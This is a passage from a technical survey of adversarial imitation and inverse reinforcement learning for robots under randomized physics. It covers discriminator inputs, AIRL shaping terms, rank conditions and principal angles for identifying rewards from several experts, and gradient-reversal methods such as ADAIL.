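2. Run the current policy in a simulator set to each $\xi_i$, and record the states, actions and next states. *Choose whether the policy receives $\xi_i$, infers it from recent experience, or ignores it.*
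3. Draw a batch of expert demonstrations. *Choose whether they all come from the source dynamics or from settings that match those of the learner.*
4. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to separate the two batches. *Choose its inputs, whether they include $\xi$, and whether one discriminator serves every setting.*
5. Convert the discriminator's output into a reward for every step the learner took.
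6. Improve the policy on those rewards and return to step 1.

Re-optimization on the frozen reward can use randomization as well, but a test of the reward alone should use the target dynamics only.

### What the discriminator receives

*Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* gives its discriminator only ten numbers per time step, which describe the velocity, rotation and height of the robot's body and the direction of gravity relative to it. The discriminator receives no joint angles or motor commands, so a change of mass affects its input only through the movement of the body. It can also receive several consecutive time steps, which adds information about acceleration and therefore about the physics.

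GAIL's discriminator receives state-action pairs. The same command produces very different forces when motor strength is randomized, and Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a reward shared by several environments must not depend on actions, because an action's effect changes with the dynamics. This argument is weaker if the expert cares about effort, since a penalty on motor torque means the same thing on any floor.

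AIRL's discriminator receives whole transitions, which contain the most information about the physics. For example, a known push and the resulting acceleration are enough to work out a box's mass. The discriminator may therefore be able to identify which setting a transition came from, even without $\xi$ as an input.

If the reward term $g$ in AIRL's score receives $\xi$ directly, it can become a separate reward for every setting, as it could when the state included a friction reading. That removes the reason for randomizing, and anyone who reuses the reward has to know the target's parameters. If only the shaping term $h$ receives $\xi$, the reward stays common to all settings. *ADAIL* (2020) instead trains the discriminator's internal features to carry no information about the parameters.

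A single discriminator that pools all settings and doesn't receive $\xi$ can also miss errors. Suppose the expert walks at 0.5 metres per second on ice and 1 metre per second on rubber, and training uses the two floors equally often. A learner that does the reverse produces the same mixture of speeds. If the discriminator receives only speed, it outputs one half everywhere and training stops with the learner wrong on both floors. A separate discriminator for each floor, or a single one that received the friction, would detect the error. Both approaches need demonstrations from each floor. If the recordings came only from rubber, separate discriminators would push the learner towards 1 metre per second on ice as well.

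### What the policy receives

A policy that ignores the parameters has to act the same way in every setting until the settings lead to different states. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes the typical result as overly conservative, especially when the parameter range is wide. In Iannotta and colleagues' pendulum test, with all three parameters varying, a policy that received the true values had an average return of −384, and one that ignored them had −575. The best of the policies that estimated the parameters from recent transitions had −382, about the same as the policy that received the true values.

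The gain was smaller on the real robot arm. The policy that ignored the parameters pushed the box to within 3 cm of the target in 69% of trials, and the best estimating policy did so in 78%. When the box's centre of mass varied too, these figures fell to 32% and 48%, and two of the three estimating policies did no better than the one that ignored the parameters. The results depended heavily on how the estimator was trained, and were better when it was trained to help predict the next state than when it was trained to output the true parameters.

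In reward learning, a policy that doesn't know the physics also causes a problem for the reward. Suppose the three-state world has its source physics in half the episodes and the swapped physics in the other half. An expert who knows which applies reaches C 71% of the time under both. A learner that doesn't know has to choose R with the same probability under both, so it reaches C 50% of the time on average, whatever that probability is. No reward can make this learner match the expert. The discriminator can keep telling the two apart, and training keeps changing the reward to correct an error caused by the learner's missing information.

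The learner can receive $\xi$ during reward learning with little drawback, because this stage runs in a simulator and the experimenter keeps only the reward. GenMimic similarly gives the friction, masses and motor strengths to a "teacher" policy, then trains a "student" policy to copy the teacher using only the last ten steps of sensor readings.

AIRL's discriminator needs the learner's action probability $\pi(a|s)$ on both the expert's transitions and the learner's. If the policy takes $\xi$ as an input, the experimenter must therefore know $\xi$ for the demonstrations, which is easy for a simulated expert but hard for a person filmed on an unknown floor. The expert may also be uncertain about the physics. A person may sensibly test an icy pavement with one foot before stepping on it, but a learner that already knows the friction has no reason to do this, so the learned reward may give a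 bonus for hesitating.

### Why the shaping term differs between settings

AIRL's shaping term $h$ recovers the expert's value function, and the value function depends on the physics even when the reward does not. For deterministic physics, a state-only reward and $\lambda = 1$, it satisfies

$$V_\xi(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\big(r(s) + \gamma\, V_\xi(T_\xi(s,a))\big)$$

A state's value depends on the transition function, which appears inside the sum that defines it. For example, suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 1 in 10 steps on a dry floor but needs 14 steps on a slippery one. With a discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring entropy, its starting position is worth 0.35 on the dry floor and 0.23 on the slippery one.

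Suppose two settings share $g$ and $h$, and each setting links all its states in the way that decomposability requires. Then $g$ and $h$ can fit the expert exactly in both settings only if the change of physics leaves the value of every state unchanged. An exact fit in the first setting requires $h = V_1 + c_1$ and $g = r + (1-\gamma)c_1$, and an exact fit in the second requires the same with $V_2$ and $c_2$. Since $g$ is shared, $c_1 = c_2$, and since $h$ is also shared, $V_1 = V_2$.

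In the three-state world, the swap is a special case because C stays reachable and $V$ is the same under both physics settings. In a "stuck" setting, the motors are so weak that both actions lead to B. The entropy-regularized expert then chooses L and R equally often, so AIRL's score for the step from A to B should be $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. Under the source physics, it should be −1.24. A shared $g$ and $h$ give this step only one score, so they can't match both values.

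If that score is −1.24, the discriminator outputs 0.37 on the step in the stuck setting, even when the learner copies the expert exactly. Logistic regression then raises the score, which also raises the reward for going left under the source physics and makes the learner there deviate from the expert. Training settles on some compromise between the two settings, and some of the error can end up in $g$, the part that the experimenter keeps.

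The remedy is to share the reward term and give each setting its own shaping term:

$$f_i(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h_i(s') - h_i(s)$$

In the example, $g$ is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, $h_i(A)$ is 1.24 under the source physics and 0.69 in the stuck setting, and every score is correct. Kleine Buening and colleagues published this form as AIRL-ME (AIRL with multiple environments), which they derive from a likelihood that adds up the demonstrations of all environments. It trains one policy and one discriminator per environment. Each policy acts only in its own environment, each discriminator compares that policy with demonstrations from the same environment, and all the discriminators update the same $g$. Kleine Buening and colleagues found AIRL's results unstable, so they average the learned reward over the last ten rounds.

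AIRL-ME suits a handful of fixed environments. With 400 parameter combinations it would need 400 policies, and with new draws in every episode it would never see the same setting twice. The natural extension is a single shaping network that takes the parameters as an input, together with a single policy that does the same:

$$f(s,s',\xi) = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s',\xi) - h(s,\xi)$$

This formula is an extrapolation from AIRL-ME, and Kleine Buening and colleagues neither propose nor test it. The formula would also remove the artificial randomness that comes from redrawing the parameters, since the physics is deterministic again once $\xi$ is given. But it requires knowing the parameters for every demonstration, and the shaping network must interpolate well between the settings it was trained on.

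Some designs need no extra input because the state already reveals the physics. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) uses one reward network and one shaping network in AIRL's score, for new environments generated by a program. If the agent's observation shows the layout, one shaping network can represent a different value function for each layout. The disadvantage is that the reward network $g$ receives the same observation, so the score's form also lets the reward vary with the layout.

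## When do demonstrations under several dynamics pin down the reward?

AIRL-ME fits one reward term to demonstrations from several physics settings. Using several settings helps only if together they rule out rewards that each one alone would allow. If we know the expert's exact policy, we can check this with linear algebra. If we only have recordings of the expert, the settings must also differ enough for the differences to show up in a limited amount of data.

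### What two experts leave open

As the formula of Cao and colleagues showed, one expert's policy leaves one free number per state. If $r_a$ lists the reward for action $a$ in every state and $T_a$ is the transition table for $a$, the rewards that fit a policy $\pi$ are

$$r_a = \lambda \log \pi_a + (I - \gamma T_a)\,v \quad \text{for every action } a$$

with one reward for each choice of the value function $v$. Replacing $v$ by $v + w$ adds $(I - \gamma T_a)w$ to the reward, which is a shaping term with potential $-w$.

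If a second expert has the same reward but acts under different physics, a reward that fits both experts must differ from the true one by a single term that is shaping under both physics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the remaining freedom as the overlap of two subspaces, one for each physics. The overlap always contains the constants, because adding the same number everywhere is shaping with a constant potential under any transition function.

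Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single expert, rather than two, whose environment changes over time, as long as the reward stays fixed and the expert adapts to each change.

### The three-state world under both physics

In the three-state world, only two features of the reward affect the choice in A. Let $x$ be the amount by which the reward for R exceeds the reward for L, and let $y$ be the amount by which the reward in C exceeds the reward in B. Under the source physics, the entropy-regularized expert goes right 71% of the time. The logarithm of the odds is then 0.9, which gives the equation

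$$x + 0.9\,y = 0.9$$

Infinitely many pairs satisfy it, including the true reward and both of the misleading rewards from the earlier example. Under the swapped physics, L leads to C, so the expert goes left 71% of the time, and the equation is

$$-x + 0.9\,y = 0.9$$

The two equations have one solution, $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is the true reward.

| Reward | $x$ | $y$ | Goes right, source physics | Goes left, swapped physics |
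|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 71% | 71% |
| Shaped, potential of 5 in C | 4.5 | −4 | 71% | 0.03% |
| Logarithm of the expert's policy | 0.9 | 0 | 71% | 29% |

Shaping under the source physics changes $x$ by 0.9 times the amount by which C's potential exceeds B's. Under the swapped physics, the same potentials change $x$ by the same amount in the opposite direction. A change to the reward can be shaping under both only if B and C have equal potentials, which rules out the potential of 5 in C.

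Two free numbers remain, the potential of A and the common potential of B and C. The first shifts the rewards of both actions in A equally. The second shifts the rewards in B and C equally and adds the same amount to both actions in A. Neither changes the policy in any world where A leads to B or C and the episode then ends. The common potential would affect the policy if L ended the episode immediately, as in the earlier example.

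Demonstrations from two experts can also identify a penalty on actions, which a state-only reward cannot represent. Suppose again that R carries an energy penalty of 1.2. The log-odds of going right are −0.3 under the source physics, and the log-odds of going left are 2.1 under the swapped physics, where the expert goes left 89% of the time. Solving the two equations gives $x = -1.2$ and $y = 1$, which identifies both the penalty and the value of C.

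### The exact condition

Cao and colleagues call a pair of MDPs value-distinguishing if the overlap contains nothing but constants. Write $T$ and $\tilde T$ for the two transition functions and $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ for the discount factors, which may also differ. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s'|s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

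can hold for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is a constant function. Their Theorem 2 states that two experts with the same reward in such a pair determine that reward up to a constant, if any reward fits both.

This definition ranges over all functions $w$ and $\tilde w$, so it is awkward to check. Rolland and colleagues turn it into a calculation. Both experts share $r_a$, so the two expressions for it must be equal. With a common discount factor, subtracting one from the other gives

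$$(I - \gamma T^1_a)\,v^1 - (I - \gamma T^2_a)\,v^2 = \lambda\,(\log \pi^2_a - \log \pi^1_a)$$

The right side contains only the experts' policies, and the left side contains the unknown value functions $v^1$ and $v^2$, which correspond to the separate shaping networks in AIRL-ME. There are $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ equations, one for each state and action, and $2|\mathcal S|$ unknowns.

The equations can never fix all the unknowns, because adding the same constant to $v^1$ and $v^2$ changes nothing on the left. The best possible rank is therefore one below the number of unknowns, and the condition is

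$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma T^1_{a_{|\mathcal A|}} & I - \gamma T^2_{a_{|\mathcal A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal S| - 1$$

The sign of the second column of blocks does not affect the rank. If the condition holds, the equations fix $v^1$ up to a constant, and the reward formula then fixes the reward up to a constant. If it fails, some pair of functions other than two equal constants can be added to $v^1$ and $v^2$, and the equations still hold. The first function in the pair cannot be constant, since the second would then have to be the same constant. Adding it to $v^1$ gives a different reward that fits both experts equally well. The condition is therefore necessary and sufficient, and Rolland and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the value-distinguishing property.

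Each further expert adds $|\mathcal S|$ unknowns and $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ equations, so with three experts the required rank is $3|\mathcal S| - 1$. With more than two actions there are more equations than unknowns, and two experts with different rewards will usually produce equations with no solution. This gives a rough check on whether the experts share a reward.

The three-state world fails the condition because, if the end of the episode counts as a fourth state, the rank is 5 and the required rank is 7. The demonstrations therefore don't determine the reward up to a constant, but the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter as long as each action in A leads to B or C. Rolland and colleagues give a separate rank test for whether the ambiguity matters in a particular new environment.

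Larger environments can easily meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues drew random transition tables for 18 states and 5 actions, and all 100 draws had the required rank of 35. They also tried a grid of 100 cells in which a move goes to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other. In one version, the reward was −30 for a move right, −20 for a move down, −10 for a move left and 0 for a move up, and this modest difference between the experts was enough for the method to recover the reward up to a constant. However, the algorithm received the experts' exact policies, which recorded demonstrations don't provide.

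Demonstrations under the same physics can also identify the reward if the experts have different discount factors. Rolland and colleagues prove that two such experts identify it if and only if the matrix $M$ has rank $|\mathcal S| - 1$, the same condition under which one expert identifies a state-only reward.

### Variables that nobody controls

Rolland and colleagues call a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, and not on the action or the rest of the state. Weather is an example, and it also makes the one-expert test fail. If the state includes an exogenous variable, demonstrations from any number of experts are not enough to identify the reward up to a constant. This is true even if the variable influences everything else and evolves differently for each expert.

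As with one expert, a bonus for rainy states never makes one action better than another. Changing the climate changes how much bonus the agent receives, but the agent's actions still can't increase it. Rolland and colleagues prove this for weather with two values, showing that a constant added to the reward in every state with one of those values is a shaping term in both experts' worlds. With more values, the demonstrations leave a separate constant undetermined for each one.

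One test of this used a grid with wind, where the state includes one of four wind directions drawn afresh at each step. Each expert faced a different distribution of wind. Adding experts reduced the ambiguity in the reward up to the fourth, but further experts didn't help, and the reward remained unidentified. In a model of a firm that invests in response to random productivity shocks, two experts gave a matrix of rank 552, far below the 799 required for identification.

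Exogenous variables leave the reward partly undetermined, but this ambiguity is mostly harmless. A bonus for rain does not mislead an agent that cannot make it rain, and in the windy grid, the reward learned from four experts produced optimal policies under a new wind distribution. The ambiguity would matter if the agent could control the variable in the target environment, or could end the episode early in bad weather.

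Restricting the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity. In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. When Rolland and colleagues allowed only weighted sums of these, demonstrations from two experts determined the weights exactly and left no free constant.

A friction coefficient drawn at the start of an episode and then held fixed is also an exogenous variable if the state includes it. The reward can then differ across friction values, so each value has the full set of free numbers that a single expert leaves, which is more than one constant.

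### Passing the test and still learning the wrong reward

The rank is either high enough or not, but recordings give only approximate policies. Suppose the second physics in the three-state world is a slightly slippery version of the source, where each action leads to the wrong state 5% of the time. The expert's log-odds of going right fall from 0.9 to 0.81, so the expert goes right 69% of the time instead of 71%. With exact policies, the two equations still have a single solution, and $y$ equals the difference between the two log-odds, divided by 0.09.

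That division magnifies any error about elevenfold. With 1,000 recorded choices under each physics, the standard error of $y$ is about 1.1, while its true value is 1, so the data can't reliably show even that C is better than B. With the fully swapped physics, the same number of recordings gives a standard error of about 0.05. The slippery world would need about 400 times as many recordings to reach that precision.

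Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more striking example with two states, 0 and 1, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Under the first expert's dynamics, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whichever action the agent takes. Under the second expert's dynamics, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The two dynamics satisfy the rank condition for any β above zero.

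A learned reward that is exactly backwards, with −1 in state 1, fits the first world perfectly, because no action matters there and the expert chooses evenly under either reward. It fits the second world almost perfectly. With β at 0.1, the expert chooses the special action in state 0 about 48% of the time under the true reward and about 52% under the backwards one.

The backwards reward does great damage in a third world, where the agent can stay in state 0 or leave it, and state 1 has no exit. The agent trained on it remains in state 0, and its entropy-regularized return is about 4.81 below the best possible. (The formula printed in the example lets the special action work from state 1 instead. That version gives a loss of only about 1.1, and the stated 4.81 follows if the action works from state 0.)

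Errors in the transition tables cause the same problem. Rolland and colleagues warn that a matrix's rank is very sensitive to small perturbations, so tables estimated from samples can satisfy the rank condition when the true ones do not. They propose computing the second-smallest singular value of the matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another rank. If the estimated tables are off by at most $\epsilon$, the true ones satisfy the condition whenever this value exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|\mathcal A|}\,\gamma$. Cao and colleagues noted earlier that the stability of the recovered reward depends on this kind of margin.

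### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much two transition functions differ for the purpose of learning rewards. Each transition function has a subspace of shaping terms, and the measure uses the principal angles between the two subspaces, which generalize the angle between two lines. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one that remains when the new directions must be at right angles to those already chosen in the same subspace.

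The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants. The second angle is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In the backwards-reward example, the two worlds satisfy the rank condition, but the second angle shrinks in proportion to β, and their shaping terms point in nearly the same directions.

Their Theorem 3.10 applies when the learned reward makes both experts optimal to within a margin $\hat\varepsilon$. The reward then transfers to every transition function on the same states and actions, with a loss of at most

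$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma_{\mathcal R}\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

Here $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal R}$, which depend on the entropy term and the set of allowed rewards, convert between errors in behaviour and errors in the reward.

An approximately optimal expert confines the reward to a band around its subspace of shaping terms. When two such bands cross at a wide angle, their overlap is small and the reward is nearly pinned down. When they cross at a shallow angle, the overlap is long and thin, so it can contain rewards far from the true one. The length of the overlap grows as $1/\sin(\theta_2/2)$, and the bound on the loss grows with its square. For small angles, halving the angle quadruples the bound.

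The theorem gives a worst-case bound with very large constants. For ordinary entropy, the bound contains the factor $\exp(2R/((1-\gamma)\tau))$, where $R$ is the largest reward and $\tau$ corresponds to $\lambda$. With two states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\tau = 1$, the multiplier on $\hat\varepsilon$ exceeds $10^{16}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open when they can be improved. The dependence on the angle is the useful part of the result, and it agrees with the 400-fold difference in recordings in the slippery example.

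For more than two experts, the theorem uses the pair with the largest second angle. The resulting bound can be loose, because three dynamics together may rule out rewards that no two of them rule out.

Their experiments test the dependence on the angle in a windy grid, this time with the wind fixed for each expert and left out of the state. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the wind pushed the agent one extra cell with probability 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The number of recordings ranged from a thousand to a million. Stronger wind increased the second angle, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and reduced the loss in two new worlds, one with a south wind and one with no wind and rearranged actions. The results support the direction of the effect the theorem predicts, but the experts were simulated and optimal, and a robotics lab would collect far fewer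 than a million recordings.

### Which physical parameters help?

Proposition 3.9 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bounds every principal angle by the difference between the two transition tables:

$$\sin\theta_{\max} \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{|\mathcal A|}}\;\lVert T^1 - T^2 \rVert$$

Varying a parameter that barely changes the transitions therefore adds little information, however wide the range. Neither their paper nor that of Rolland and colleagues examines the parameters of a robot simulator, but elementary mechanics suggests that varying several of them may add little.

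Changing friction has little effect on a foot that never slips. If a slow walk needs a coefficient of only 0.3, every value in the 0.4 to 1.25 range used for the GenMimic humanoid gives the same motion. Mass doesn't affect how a sliding box comes to rest under friction alone, because the friction force and the inertia are both proportional to mass. Raising every mass and every motor's strength by 20% leaves a rigid robot's accelerations unchanged, so different parameter settings can give the same physics. A stiff position controller also hides moderate changes in mass, because it pushes harder until the joint reaches its commanded angle.

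A large change in the transitions can also fail to pin down the reward. In the backwards-reward example with β at zero, the probability of reaching state 0 falls from 0.75 in one world to 0.25 in the other, but the second angle is zero because the action does not affect the outcome in either world.

Changing the dynamics helps identify the reward when it alters what the agent's actions achieve. A disabled leg, a steering bias or a threefold range of motor strength changes the effect of each command, so an expert who adapts has to reveal something about the goal. But the expert must have had time to adapt. Someone on ice for the first time may still walk as if on rubber, and we would then mistake a habit for a preference.

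### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Some dynamics reveal much more about the reward than others, so it makes sense to choose them deliberately. Villin and colleagues study a learner that picks one dynamics from a fixed, finite set in each round, and an expert then demonstrates the task under it. The aim is to find a reward that minimizes the worst loss over the whole set.

For each setting, the method computes how strongly the optimal policy would respond to small changes in the reward. A few demonstrations are enough to detect a change that has a large effect on behaviour, but shaping terms have no effect and so cannot be detected. The method adds up this information over all the demonstrations so far and searches for the setting that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still poorly determined.

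The calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward to start from, so the algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, cycle through the available settings in turn, collecting demonstrations in each.
2. Estimate the reward from everything collected so far.
3. Compute the information gain of every setting, and request the next demonstrations where it is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

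Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst loss over the available set is at most of order

$$\frac{d_*\,d_U}{n\,m}$$

up to logarithmic factors, after $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations each. Here $d_U$ counts the independent directions of the reward that the available settings can reveal together, and $d_*$ adjusts that number for noise in the demonstrations. For a fixed $m$, the error falls as $1/n$. The number of available settings affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For plain cycling, the corresponding guarantee grows with the number of settings, because cycling keeps returning to ones that have nothing new to offer. Drawing the physics at random for each demonstration should waste recordings in the same way.

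The guarantee assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the expert is optimal with a known degree of randomness, and the warm-up lasts long enough. Nobody can compute the required length in practice, so the experiments use a third of the budget.

The main test used a set of 100 mazes with randomly placed walls, in which an agent had to reach one of three goals and wait there. A version that skipped the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling reached with 100, hence the claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations. The two-phase version, which is closer to the theorem, caught up after about 60. The mazes had 49 positions and the experts were simulated, so the factor of five may not carry over to robots.

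A second set of experiments used groups of ten random worlds and varied how much the worlds in a group differed. When all ten left the same ambiguity in the reward, choosing among them brought no benefit, and plain imitation did as well as reward learning. When all ten were about equally different from one another, the method ended up close to cycling through them. It helped most in mixed groups, where it concentrated on worlds that shared a lot with the others and on the one most unlike the rest.

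It also often chose mazes that nobody could solve. If walls block every goal but leave the rest open, an entropy-regularized expert wanders evenly, which reveals that no reachable cell is worth more than another. The "stuck" setting of the three-state world, where both actions lead to B, is similarly informative. The expert chooses L and R equally often, so $x = 0$, and the source physics then gives $y = 1$. The agent can never reach C in the stuck setting, yet the estimate is still about half as precise as with the swapped physics. Designers who keep only settings where the task succeeds may therefore discard useful ones.

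### Why the expert has to face the new physics

The new information in the equation that combines the two experts comes from the right side, which is the difference between what the expert did under one physics and under the other. A simulator can easily produce the transition tables on the left for any friction or mass, but it can't produce the right side without the reward.

A learner's behaviour under the new physics cannot replace expert demonstrations there. The learner acts on its current reward, so its runs reflect what that reward implies, and only a comparison with the expert under the same physics can show that the implication is wrong. For each physics setting, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's reward-learning algorithm subtracts the expert's occupancy measure from the learner's. It then updates the reward using the sum of these differences, so it needs expert recordings from every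 setting it uses.

In the three-state world, if only the learner runs under the swapped physics, we have just one equation about the expert, $x + 0.9y = 0.9$. All three rewards in the table satisfy it, including the one under which an agent would go to the worthless state 99.97% of the time.

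## What happens if only the learner's physics is randomized?

Running the learner under new physics adds no information about the expert, but it changes the learned reward. Because only the learner's data come from many physics settings, the discriminator can tell expert from learner by physics as well as by behaviour.

### The reward as a density ratio

Let $x$ stand for whatever the discriminator receives: a state, a state-action pair or a whole transition. Write $\rho^E_0(x)$ for how often $x$ occurs in the expert's data under the source dynamics, and $\rho^\pi_\xi(x)$ for how often it occurs in the learner's data under setting $\xi$, with each distribution scaled to sum to one. The learner's pooled data then have the distribution

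$$\bar\rho^\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\,\rho^\pi_\xi(x)$$

If the discriminator trains on equal amounts of both kinds of data, its output at $x$ affects the objective only through $\rho^E_0 \log D + \bar\rho^\pi \log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives the best possible output:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{\rho^E_0(x)}{\rho^E_0(x) + \bar\rho^\pi(x)}$$

*DexDICE* (2026) uses the same closed form to estimate ratios between datasets. The reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ becomes $\log(\rho^E_0/\bar\rho^\pi)$. This agrees with a general result in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) that the raw score of an ideal classifier, trained on equally frequent classes, is the logarithm of their density ratio. The reward is high where the expert's data are denser than the learner's, whatever the reason for the difference.

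Now suppose that the source dynamics are one of a finite number of settings, with probability $p_0$. Multiplying and dividing by $\rho^\pi_0$, the learner's distribution under the source dynamics, splits the reward in two:

$$\log\frac{\rho^E_0(x)}{\bar\rho^\pi(x)} = \log\frac{\rho^E_0(x)}{\rho^\pi_0(x)} + \log\frac{P(\text{source}\mid x)}{p_0}$$

The behaviour term, $\log(\rho^E_0/\rho^\pi_0)$, compares expert and learner under the same physics, as ordinary adversarial imitation does. The physics term contains $P(\text{source}\mid x)$, the probability that learner data $x$ came from the source dynamics. Anything in $x$ that suggests unfamiliar physics lowers this term, so it lowers the reward just as non-expert behaviour does.

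Suppose the learner's physics is drawn from ten equally likely settings, including the source, and each transition reveals which setting produced it. If the learner already matches the expert under the source dynamics, the behaviour term is zero there, but the physics term is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ on source transitions and minus infinity on all others. The discriminator can then classify 95% of a balanced batch correctly from the physics alone.

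AIRL has the same problem. Its score $f$ equals this log-ratio plus $\log\pi$, so when the learner matches the expert in the source, $f$ is the expert's advantage plus the physics term. Training then has to split the physics term between $g$ and $h$. The recovery result of Fu and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that the expert and learner have the same dynamics.

### When the shortcut does damage

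The physics term does damage when the agent's actions affect how much the data reveal about the physics. A robot that takes fast steps on ice slips, which reveals the ice, while one that shuffles or stands still moves much as it would on rubber. The term therefore rewards standing still on ice, even if the expert's task is to run. If every step revealed the physics equally clearly, the term would be the same throughout an episode, because the agent cannot choose its friction coefficient, and it wouldn't change the ranking of policies in episodes of fixed length.

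Variable-length episodes add another distortion. A large negative reward on every unfamiliar step encourages the agent to end the episode early. Many implementations instead use $-\log(1-D)$, which *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives as an example. That reward is close to zero on unfamiliar steps and never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, 2025) separates estimating the density ratio from turning it into a reward, and argues that researchers have neglected the second step.

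If the discriminator separates the learner's transitions from the demonstrations too easily, the policy may also get no informative reward. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) calls this saturation and describes it happening early in training, when the discriminator classifies every transition correctly. Randomized physics makes saturation more likely because the learner's transitions differ from the demonstrations even when the behaviour is the same.

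Stable training curves do not rule out a bad reward either. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop ball game, GAIL's discriminator stayed near chance, at 55% to 60% accuracy, but the agent drifted passively towards the centre and played poorly. The paper suggests that the discriminator may have separated the data by the size of the actions alone. When probed, the discriminator also gave higher scores for staying close to the ball, which is sensible, but its scores varied only within a narrow range.

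### The three-state world with a randomized learner

In the three-state world, the expert always goes right, which is optimal under the source physics. The untrained learner chooses L and R equally often, and half its episodes use the swapped physics. Scores are log-ratios, with a floor of −5 in place of minus infinity where only the learner's data appear.

A discriminator on state-action pairs gives both R and C a score of $\log 2 = 0.69$, because the expert always takes R and reaches C, while the learner does each half the time. L and B get −5. The scores are the same without randomization, because a learner that chooses at random reaches C half the time under either physics.

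Freeze each possible reward after this update and re-optimize in the swapped physics, where L leads to C and R leads to B:

| Discriminator's input | L, then C | R, then B | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and action | −5 + 0.9 × 0.69 = −4.38 | 0.69 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.81 | B |
| State only | 0 + 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62 | 0 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 | C |
| Whole transition | −5 + 0.9 × 0.69 = −4.38 | −5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −9.5 | C |

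The state-action reward leads the agent to the worthless state, and would do so with any floor below zero. The state-only reward works, but its scores would be the same without randomization.

A discriminator that takes whole transitions as input scores the expert's step from A to C via R at $\log 4 = 1.39$, and half of that score is the physics term. In the swapped physics, both possible first steps get the floor score of −5, because neither ever occurs in the expert's data. The first step's score therefore doesn't favor either choice, and the agent chooses C only because of the score for the final state. In a longer task where every step reveals the physics, all the steps could get the floor score.

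This calculation is an illustration, not a published experiment, and it covers only the first discriminator update. For the state-action case, we can also work out the end point of training if we leave out the entropy term, use the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and let the learner observe which physics applies. Under the swapped physics, the learner cannot copy both the expert's action and the expert's final state, so it settles on going right 62% of the time. At that point, either action earns a reward of 0.81.

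Without randomization, the returns at the corresponding end point are 0.69 for R and 0.62 for L in the swapped world, if L and B still score zero. Randomizing the learner's physics removes this mild preference for the wrong action but doesn't create one for the right action. The reward is still learned from demonstrations in which R and C always went together.

### Gradient reversal

The same shortcut appears in third-person imitation, where the expert's recordings show a different viewpoint or body. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, predicted that an ordinary discriminator would quickly learn the differences between the two environments and classify by those. They split the discriminator into early layers, which extract features, and later layers, which judge whether the behaviour is expert. They added another classifier that tries to tell from the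 features which environment the data came from.

A gradient reversal layer sits between the features and the added classifier. It passes values forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradients it passes back. Training therefore makes the added classifier better at recognizing the environment, while changing the feature layers to make the environment harder to recognize. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much this effect on the features counts relative to the main task of telling expert from learner.

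The method worked on three simple simulated tasks learned from images: moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and balancing a pendulum. It performed much worse on all three without gradient reversal. Setting $\lambda$ too low left features that still revealed the environment, and setting it too high destroyed information needed for the reward. The method failed on the pendulum task when the camera angle changed, because the invariant features retained too little information.

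Stadie and colleagues also collected behaviour from a non-expert in the expert's environment. Without such data, the discriminator cannot separate the expert's behaviour from features of the expert's environment. In learner-side randomization, the learner's own episodes under the source dynamics can provide this data if the designer samples those dynamics often enough.

### How ADAIL works

Lu and Tompson's *ADAIL*, short for adaptive adversarial imitation learning, applies gradient reversal to randomized physics. All the demonstrations come from one source environment, 16 for each robot, and the learner trains on parameters $c$ drawn uniformly from a range. The training loop is the usual randomized one, with state-action pairs as the discriminator's input and $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward. ADAIL adds three parts to it:

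- The policy receives the true $c$ as an extra input.
- An additional output of the discriminator, the parameter-predicting head, learns to estimate $c$ from the learner's data. A gradient reversal layer separates this head from the layers that both outputs share.
- A separate network learns to estimate $c$ from a state, an action and the next state.

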